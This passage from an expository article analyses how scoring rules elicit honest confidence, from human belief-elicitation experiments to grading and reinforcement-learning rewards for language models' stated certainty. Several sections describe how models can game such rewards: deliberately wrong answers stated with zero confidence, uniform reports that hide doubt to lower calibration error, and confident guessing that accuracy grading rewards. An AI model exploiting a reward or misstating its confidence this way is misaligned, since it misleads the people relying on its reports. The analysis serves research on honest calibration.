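Organisers can avoid risk aversion by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, the payments in the table become percentages. The forecaster who is 80% sure and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of the prize if she is right and a 36% chance if she is wrong, or 84% overall. Since she can only win the prize or not, her risk aversion no longer matters, and she should report honestly as long as she wants the best overall chance of winning.

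Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, the computer selected a red or a blue urn. The experimenters told participants the chance that it was red (2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten) and asked them to report this chance. An honest participant only had to repeat the number. Danz and colleagues call any other answer a false report.

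The experimenters told every participant that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payment.

| Information about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports, given chance not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of the procedure as well | 24.5% | 27.8% |
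| The description, the exact chances of winning for every report, and feedback | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| All of this and a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Participants who saw the exact chances gave false reports almost twice as often as those who knew only that accuracy was best. False reports missed by 17 points on average, so most were not slips of the cursor. They also tended towards 50%. When the given probability was not 50%, 28% of reports from participants who saw the exact chances lay between that probability and 50%, compared with 6% from those who did not see them. Only 15% of participants who saw the chances reported the given probability in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who did not.

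Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a harder task than repeating a number. In each round, participants also saw two balls drawn from the selected urn and revised their report after each draw. When the correct answer was well away from the middle and the ends of the scale, 11.6% of the reports from people who saw the exact chances were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those from people who did not.

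These results don't show that the payment makes people report honestly. In the version with the fewest false reports, participants knew about the prize and had been told that accuracy was best, but they didn't know how the payment worked, so they may simply have followed the advice.

### Why people left the honest report

Risk aversion is a poor explanation for these false reports, since the binarized rule removes its effect for anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Danz and colleagues also measured risk attitudes through choices between sure sums and lotteries, and found no relation to false reports. They then repeated the comparison with an ordinary quadratic rule. When the given chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false with full information and 25.6% without numbers. Risk attitudes again did not predict who misreported, although they don't rule out risk aversion as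 a cause under the quadratic rule.

A more likely reason is that the honest report is hard to recognise as the best one. A participant sees two chances of winning, one for each urn. When the given chance is 0.8, changing her report from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers one chance of winning from 96% to 91% and raises the other from 36% to 51%. That looks like a good exchange unless she weights the two changes by 0.8 and 0.2, and even then her overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point. Some participants seem to have misread the choice. One wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent" was the best way to make money, though when the given chance is 0.8 it lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 75%.

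The calculator did this weighting for them, and false reports no longer leaned towards the middle. Danz and colleagues use the differences between versions to estimate that about 38% of the false reports under full information came from the task, such as confusion about the question, and 25% from failure to combine the two chances. They attribute the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives. For example, some people may prefer a better chance of winning if the unlikely urn was drawn, even when they know this lowers their overall chance. These shares are rough, because they come from comparing different groups of people, and the calculator's effect was only borderline statistically significant.

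Danz and colleagues also ran a version that did not ask for beliefs. Participants saw the pairs of chances and the probability of red, and picked the pair they liked best. A large majority did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and their choices leaned towards the middle. This suggests that misreporting comes at least partly from the incentives, and not only from how people understand a request for a probability.

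### What people learn from feedback

In another version, participants were given no numbers at the start but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, even though they lowered the chance of winning under the binarized rule. Nelson and Bessler's subjects had also moved away from honest reports with experience, but under their linear rule doing so earned them more.

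When the given chance was not 50%, reports that erred towards the nearer end of the scale rose from 15% to 28%, while those that erred towards the middle rose from 3% to 9%. These figures fit badly with Danz and colleagues' view that the rise is further evidence of a pull towards the middle. Errors towards the nearer end may have become more common because the feedback covered only the urn that the computer had selected. If red is likely, it usually comes up, and a participant then sees that a higher report on red would have given her a better chance of winning. She would have to average over many rounds to learn that reporting higher is a mistake.

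Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010) gave subjects a different display of the quadratic score and a short learning period, and concluded that people needed both in order to understand the rule. The truth-only log score might need less teaching, because a forecaster can see without weighing probabilities that reporting certainty is best. None of the three experiments used that rule, so they don't show how quickly people would discover this.

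### Effects on research findings

Distorted reports can mislead a researcher who treats them as beliefs. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund on gender and competition, in which people add up numbers and compete in groups of four. When participants saw no numbers about the payment, women rated their chance of finishing first 15 points lower than men with the same performance did. When participants saw the exact chances of payment, the gap was 4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A researcher with only the second set of reports would have found no gender difference in confidence.

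With about 70 people in each version, this is weaker evidence than the urn experiment. The two gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could account for the difference. There was also no known right answer to compare the reports with. But the gap changed in the direction that a pull towards the middle would produce, and Danz and colleagues could not recover the first result by correcting the second set of reports. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

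## How grading schemes for language models treat stated certainty

Most tests of language models score the answers and ignore the stated confidence. The grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the main result is the share of right answers. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, whatever confidence x the model states. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report scores the same as any other. A model that guesses a date of birth and adds "I am certain" gets the same score as one that makes the same guess and adds "this is probably wrong".

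Accuracy grading favours answering over abstaining because "I don't know" scores 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep producing confident falsehoods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

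*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same group, gives an example of the effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

### Charging for wrong answers

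Kalai and colleagues propose that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, the expected score is above 0 when p is greater than t and below 0 when p is less than t, so answering helps only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. The deduction for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0 has no deduction, which is the same as accuracy grading. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5, −0.6 at 0.75 and −3 at 0.9.

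In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested stated confidence thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. But with deductions of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence.

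A model can also score below zero because it doesn't apply the threshold, even if its estimate of p is accurate. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. All 12 scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain", average abstention at that threshold rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9. Abstention should have risen or stayed the same.

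Moon also told the models how likely a given answer was to be right, so they had nothing to estimate, and asked them whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. These models are much smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did at least respond to the threshold. But the result means that a negative score alone can't show whether a model is overconfident or is failing to follow the rule.

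### From thresholds to the Brier score

With a single threshold, the grader learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. He can recover the confidence by averaging over all thresholds. The model gives an answer and a confidence x, and the grader treats the model as answering at every threshold below x and abstaining at every one above. He multiplies each score by (1 − t) and averages the results over all t from 0 to 1.

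If the answer is right, it earns 1 − t at each threshold below x, and the average is

∫₀ˣ (1 − t) dt = x − x²/2.

If the answer is wrong, the deduction of t/(1 − t) becomes t after the multiplication, and the average is

−∫₀ˣ t dt = −x²/2.

Doubling both scores gives 2x − x², which equals 1 − (1 − x)², for a right answer and −x² for a wrong one. This is the Brier score plus one point for a right answer. The extra point doesn't depend on x, so the best report is still x = p. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same doubled score and uses it as a training reward.

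The factor (1 − t) keeps thresholds near 1, where the deductions grow without limit, from dominating the average. In the 2026 version of the proposal, Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These scores already include the factor, because subtracting t from each gives the original scores multiplied by (1 − t), so a plain average over thresholds is enough.

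Without the factor, the average is x for a right answer and x + ln(1 − x) for a wrong one. This rule is also strictly proper. It is Pettigrew's enhanced log score for the claim "my answer is wrong", with one point added. The penalty for stating certainty in a wrong answer is infinite. More generally, if the grader gives threshold t a weight w(t), the slope of the expected score is w(x)(p − x)/(1 − x). If the weights are positive, the slope is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above it, so only the honest report, x = p, maximises the expected score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves a general theorem of this kind.

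The extra point for being right matters because a model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report on an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.24. The model could instead score 0, the highest possible, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the extra point, an honest report on an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

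### A calibration score that rewards certainty

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a public test set. After each answer, they had the model rate its confidence that the answer was right, from 1 to 100. A rating of x added x points if the answer was right and subtracted x points if it was wrong. They call the average over the 200 questions a confidence calibration score.

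This is the linear rule, under which the best report is always at one end of the scale. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average "calibration score" of 12 if it always says 60, which is perfectly calibrated, and 20 if it always says 100.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from each model's accuracy. They show what the model would have scored if its stated certainty had always been 100, and if it had always equalled its percentage of right answers.

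| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Reported score | Always 100 | Always its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 42.7 | 33.0 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 39.4 | 31.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | −8.9 | −27.0 | −9.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first, and Saadat and Nemzer say its confidence was well aligned with correctness. It scored 13,795 points and would have scored 13,800 by reporting a confidence of 100 on every answer. The simplest explanation is that it reported 100 almost every time, including on most of its 31 wrong answers, although other combinations of reports could produce the same total.

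They interpret Llama-4-Scout's negative score as systematic overconfidence. But a model with the same accuracy that always reported a confidence of 36.5 would be perfectly calibrated and would score −9.9, slightly worse than Llama-4-Scout. If a model always reports the same confidence, the sign of its score depends only on whether it gets more than half of its answers right.

The scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more informative, because they show that both models were less confident on average when they were wrong. A model beats a constant report of 100 only if it lowers its reports by more points in total on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Both models did so despite having about twice as many right answers as wrong ones. Llama-4-Scout also beat a constant report of 100, but it could have done so without telling right answers from wrong ones, since a constant report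 of 33 earns −8.9.

Saadat and Nemzer did not mention the scoring rule when they asked models about their confidence, so the results don't show that any model exploited it. The harm comes from how the score ranks models, and from what would happen if a developer used it to choose or train them.

### Why two common measures are not proper scores

Researchers more often measure calibration by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model can bring this error to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, so it has no incentive to reveal which answers are doubtful. On a test of limited length, a model can even score better by hiding them.

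Suppose a model gives 100 answers that each have a 90% chance of being right and 100 that each have a 50% chance. If it honestly reports 0.9 and 0.5, chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.032. If it reports 0.7 for everything, the average error falls to about 0.023, because all 200 answers go into one bin, where an unlucky run in one group can cancel a lucky run in the other. The honest reports correctly receive the better Brier score, with an average of −0.17 compared with −0.21.

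Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so a model that should report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three answers gets the same AUROC if it reports 1, 0.99 and 0.98. The measure therefore doesn't discourage such exaggeration.

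AUC can also reward ranking answers in the wrong order. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) proves that a forecaster can sometimes raise her expected AUC by misstating her probabilities. Suppose a model gives four answers, A, B, C and D. There is a 45% chance that only A is right and a 55% chance that only B and C are right, so D is certainly wrong.

Honest reports rank B and C, at 0.55, above A, at 0.45. If A is the only right answer, it outranks one of the three wrong answers, so the AUROC is 1/3. If B and C are right, the AUROC is 1. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.45 × 1/3 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.70. Ranking A first gives an AUROC of 1 if A is right and 1/2 if B and C are right, for an expected value of 0.725. The dishonest order scores higher because AUROC averages over pairs of right and wrong answers, and each pair counts for more when there are fewer of them.

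AUROC and calibration error are still useful for describing reports that a model has already made. AUROC measures whether wrong answers tend to have lower stated confidence than right ones, which calibration error does not measure. Either becomes unsafe when a developer uses it alone as a target.

### What recent models state

Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 in *Beyond 0–100* (first titled *Rescaling Confidence*). The questions came from three standard tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the scale's 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports.

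| Model | Commonest report (share) | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 81% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 76% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 79% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 72% | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 78% | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 68% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The most common confidence reports were too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right 79% of the time when its stated confidence was 100, and GPT-5.2's were right 85% of the time when its stated confidence was 95. The AUROC figures show that lower confidence still tended to go with wrong answers, so the reports carry some information. Dai and Wang warn that calibration error becomes unreliable when reports cluster around a few values, as they do here, because most bins are nearly empty.

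The confidence numbers that models report partly reflect writing habits. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 60, meaning no confidence, to 100, the models' reports clustered more tightly near the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than half of each model's reports were still multiples of five, and up to 21% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the scale. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the usual scale.

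Not all language models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and graded their stated confidence by the Brier score. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at −0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored −0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored −0.367, and most of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

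ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and reports 25%, for an expected score of −0.1875. Five models did worse. That doesn't prove they were miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model can also score below −0.1875, as one that is always 70% sure does. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a clearer case. The lowest expected score for a calibrated model is −0.25, when it reports 0.5 for everything, and −0.367 is well below that.

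The benchmark also treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so that models don't gain by refusing hard questions. But if a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, refusing still gives a higher expected score (−0.1875) than answering and reporting 60% confidence (−0.24). Adding a point for each right answer would reverse this, giving an expected 0.36 for answering and 0.06 for refusing.

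### Whether the grading caused the overconfidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so accuracy grading encourages guessing throughout development. Their evidence is strongest for the claim that accuracy grading rewards guessing. They had each of four models answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary prompts, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 and the grader deducted a point for each error, the same method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

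A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have reason to reject a method that reduces false answers. The experiment doesn't show that developers have done so, or that a model trained under another grading scheme would be less confident.

Accuracy grading also explains guessing better than it explains stated certainty. It rewards answering over abstaining, but it doesn't reward attaching 95% to the answer instead of 60%. It would push confidence upwards if graders marked hedged answers as wrong, and Kalai and colleagues say that binary grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty. That applies to hedges in the wording of an answer and less clearly to a separate percentage. The linear rule rewards certainty, but it would push reports to the ends of the scale, whereas four of Dai and Wang's six models most often gave 90 or 95.

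Other parts of training could raise confidence too. Moon compared four small models after training on example answers and after the next stage, preference training, which teaches a model to produce the responses that judges prefer. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9 percentage points higher after preference training. He measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, which may differ from the confidence it would have stated. The stages also differ in their data and methods, and Moon treats the comparison as observational. To isolate the effect of a grading rule, researchers have to train copies of the same model under different rules and compare the confidence the copies state.

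## Training experiments that reward language models for stated confidence

Researchers usually use reinforcement learning to train copies of a model under different grading rules. The model answers many questions, a program turns each response into a number called the reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. If the reward includes a strictly proper score for stated confidence, honest reports should receive the highest reward on average. But the proofs of this assume that the answer being scored is fixed, and a language model also chooses its answer.

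### When the model chooses what to be confident about

Under the Brier score alone, a model can earn the highest possible score by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. The two-sided log score has the same weakness.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) fix this by adding one point for a right answer. The same point appears when a grader averages over confidence thresholds. With the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected total of p², which is always higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

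The size of the reward for being right matters. Let λ be that reward and S(x,1) and S(x,0) the scores for a right and a wrong answer. At the honest report, the expected total is λp + p S(p,1) + (1 − p) S(p,0). If p increases slightly, the total changes at the rate

λ + S(p,1) − S(p,0).

The report changes too, but a tiny change from its best value makes no difference to the expected total. Better answers therefore never lower the expected total if S(p,0) − S(p,1) is at most λ for every p. In other words, the reward for being right must be at least as large as the most that any report's score could rise if the answer were wrong instead of right.

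Under the Brier score, S(p,0) − S(p,1) is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so one point for a correct answer is just enough to keep it from scoring below a wrong answer given with the same confidence. With half a point, the expected total at calibrated confidence p would be p² − p/2, so an answer with a nonzero but less than even chance of being correct would score worse on average than an answer certain to be wrong.

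Under the two-sided log score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. With one point for a right answer, the expected total is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance p that the answer is right | Brier alone | Brier plus 1 if right | Two-sided log plus 1 if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
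| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is negative until p reaches about 0.65, so when the model's best attempt is less likely than that to be right, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward. A larger reward for correct answers shrinks this problem but doesn't remove it. With a reward of five points, an answer that is certain to be wrong still has a higher expected reward than one with less than about a 1.8% chance of being right.

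Damani and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper scoring rule, a large enough finite reward for being right makes it optimal to give the best answer with an honest confidence. A developer who prefers the logarithmic rule can bound it by treating confidences below 0.001 as 0.001 and those above 0.999 as 0.999. A reward of about seven points for a right answer would then be enough.

### Correctness plus the Brier score

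Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which are mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed none, one or both of these two paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete. They rewarded one copy only for correctness. The other received the combined reward and wrote out its reasoning, its answer, a discussion of what might be wrong and a confidence from 0 to 1. For each question, the training method generated 32 responses and favoured those that scored above the group's average.

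They also trained a separate classifier, as large as the original model, to predict whether the correctness-only copy's answers were right. The new tasks in the table are six tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense and science that they did not use in training.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
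| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, confidence from the classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and greatly reduced the calibration error. On the new tasks it did better than the classifier, but its average error of 0.21 is still large.

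A model that always stated complete certainty would get the same figures as the correctness-only copy. If it is right 63% of the time and always reports a confidence of 1, its calibration error is 0.37 and its AUROC is 0.5, as in the table. The same holds on the new tasks. The original model can't have been quite as certain, because its average confidence was at most its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 0.93 on both HotpotQA and the new tasks.

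This is some evidence that accuracy grading raises stated confidence even though it doesn't reward confidence directly, but it comes from one small model that was already very overconfident. The copy trained only for correctness also had no practice in stating confidence, and Damani and colleagues got its confidence figure by adding a request for it after the model's answer.

The two copies differed in their instructions as well as their rewards, since only one had learned to discuss its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues therefore asked the correctness-only copy to discuss its uncertainty too, but this lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the other copy to leave the discussion out, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. So most of the improvement came from the reward.

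The results were less clear after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier also reached 0.10. The classifier was also better at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. The combined reward matched that AUROC only when the model was first trained on 500 discussions of uncertainty written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. That version's accuracy on non-mathematical tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the extra training and 47.8% for the original model.

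### A log score on answers already given

Earlier researchers mostly trained models to imitate confidence labels, according to the review in *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025). In 2022, Mielke and colleagues took labels from a separate probe in their work on "linguistic calibration", and Lin and colleagues took them from a model's measured accuracy. Leng and colleagues later found that the reward models used in preference training favour responses that state high confidence. A model that imitates labels can be only as well calibrated as the labels, so *Rewarding Doubt* instead rewards confidence by a scoring rule.

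They use the two-sided log score without any reward for being right, and avoid the chosen-answer problem in another way. After the model writes its answer, training treats that answer as part of the question and rewards only the confidence that follows. The model gains nothing from a deliberate mistake, because training doesn't reward the choice of answer. Damani and colleagues warn that an earlier version of this method could teach models to make such mistakes, but the warning doesn't apply when the answer is fixed in this way. The answers could still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce the answer and the confidence. In the main experiment, accuracy was 63.1% both before and after training.

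The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward function converts this number to a probability and keeps it between 0.001 and 0.999, so a 10 on a wrong answer scores −6.9 instead of minus infinity. Bani-Harouni and colleagues then rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward.

Because the scale is coarse, the report that earns the highest expected reward is not always the one nearest the true probability. When an answer has between a 95% and about a 97.8% chance of being right, a report of 9 earns a higher expected reward than a report of 10, although 10 is nearer.

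Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and then tested on two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and medicine. The probe in the table is a small network that uses the model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Each cell gives calibration error, then AUROC.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
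| Stated, before training | 0.35, 0.59 | 0.28, 0.54 | 0.45, 0.51 |
| Trained probe | 0.02, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.54 | 0.21, 0.55 |
| Stated, after log-score training | 0.02, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.64 | 0.11, 0.66 |

Training almost eliminated the calibration error on TriviaQA, and the stated confidence beat a common alternative that measures agreement among ten sampled answers (0.11 and 0.82). The benefit carried over only partly beyond TriviaQA, as calibration improved a great deal on the medical questions but not on the common-sense ones, where the model only got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

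Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model to list several answers to each question and state its confidence in each. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to about 0.08 or 0.11 (the paper gives both figures). The model trained only on single answers had an error of 0.18 on this task.

When the TriviaQA experiment was repeated with four other models, Llama-3.1-8B again came close to perfect calibration, with an error of 0.03. The errors for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B started between 0.32 and 0.53 and fell to 0.09, 0.13 and 0.15 respectively. Calibration after training therefore differed widely between models, although the strictly proper reward was the same. In all four cases, a probe trained on the same model had a lower calibration error, so the information needed for better calibration was available.

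### Scoring every possible confidence at once

Reinforcement learning scores only the confidence that the model happens to write. *ConfTuner* instead scores every number that it could have written. The method takes the model's token probabilities for the numbers 0 to N, where N is 100 for percentages, and rescales them to sum to one. Call them q₀ to q_N. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss with its sign reversed is

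−Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get on this answer if it drew its stated confidence from those probabilities many times.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for always writing i is −p(1 − p) − (i/N − p)². The expected score for the whole distribution is the average of these values, weighted by q:

−p(1 − p) − Σ qᵢ (i/N − p)².

The expected score is linear in q because it is the average of the tokens' expected scores, weighted by q. That average can't exceed the highest of those scores, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the token closest to p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model that always writes "60" has an expected score of −0.24. One that always writes "90" gets −0.33, and one that writes each half the time gets −0.285.

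The linear rule for confidence also has its optimum at an extreme, which is harmful because its extremes are reports of 0 and 1. Here, each extreme means always writing the same number for this answer, and that number can be anywhere on the scale. A model that always writes "60" is still reporting doubt about its answer. Spreading probability over several numbers would only make the report less precise.

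*ConfTuner* trains on only 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The table shows three open models' results on HotpotQA and their average results on four tests not used in training: school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA calibration error | HotpotQA AUROC | New tasks, calibration error | New tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
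| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |

The experiment compared the new loss with two earlier training methods, LACIE and SaySelf, and with averaging the confidence from three repeated prompts. On HotpotQA, the lowest calibration errors among these alternatives were 0.30 for Llama, 0.55 for Ministral and 0.54 for Qwen, and the new loss did better on all three models. Qwen was still badly overconfident with the new loss. It answered 29% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.42 is consistent with an average confidence of about 0.7.

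Accuracy mostly stayed close to its original level, but it fell by about three points for Llama on HotpotQA and by more than five for Ministral on multi-step reasoning. The loss does not reward worse answers, so these falls are probably side effects of changing shared weights.

The trained Llama model also rated answers written by GPT-4o, and its ratings had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings. The Llama model therefore learned, at least partly, to recognise hard questions and doubtful answers, even when another model wrote the answers, and not only to recognise its own limits.

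### Narrow habits at the start of training

Training may not produce honest confidence reports even when they provably score best. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied one obstacle in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampling ten responses to each of many mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and most of its wrong answers also came with high confidence.

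A model learns from the reports it tries, so it learns slowly about reports it rarely makes. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure to change how often the model makes report i is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability that it makes the report, uᵢ is the report's expected score and J is the average expected score of its current reports. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%. The honest report has an expected Brier score of −0.25, compared with −0.45 for the usual one. The pressure towards it is only 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. If the model made the two reports equally often, the pressure would be 0.05, or 25 times as strong. In a group of eight sampled responses, there is also a 92% chance that none states 0.5.

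*ConfTuner* scores every confidence number, so its training doesn't depend on which number is sampled. However, its update for each number's token is also proportional to πᵢ, the probability the model gives that token.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence reports stayed clustered around a few values. The trained model answered 91% of problems correctly on one mathematics test and 52% on a harder one, yet its average confidence was only about ten points lower on the harder test. Training had lowered its confidence overall, but not enough on hard problems.

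Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and they give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's correctness, coded 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model is right in 30 of its 50 attempts, its success rate is 0.6, so the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the success rate. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones therefore still does best by reporting 0.6.

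If the model can tell its right responses from its wrong ones to some extent, the targets no longer exactly match its honest confidence. Suppose one of its responses to this question has a 90% chance of being right, given its reasoning. The average target for such a response is about 0.75, halfway between 0.9 and the success rate.

About 61% of the targets were 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. Wang and colleagues therefore selected 349 examples for each of 100 target values, so that training would cover the whole scale. This selection breaks the proof's assumption that responses appear as often as the model produces them. The model learned confidence from all the selected responses but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

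They then trained Qwen3-8B using five reinforcement-learning methods, with and without this practice. The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight general reasoning tests. The results after practice are to the right of each arrow.

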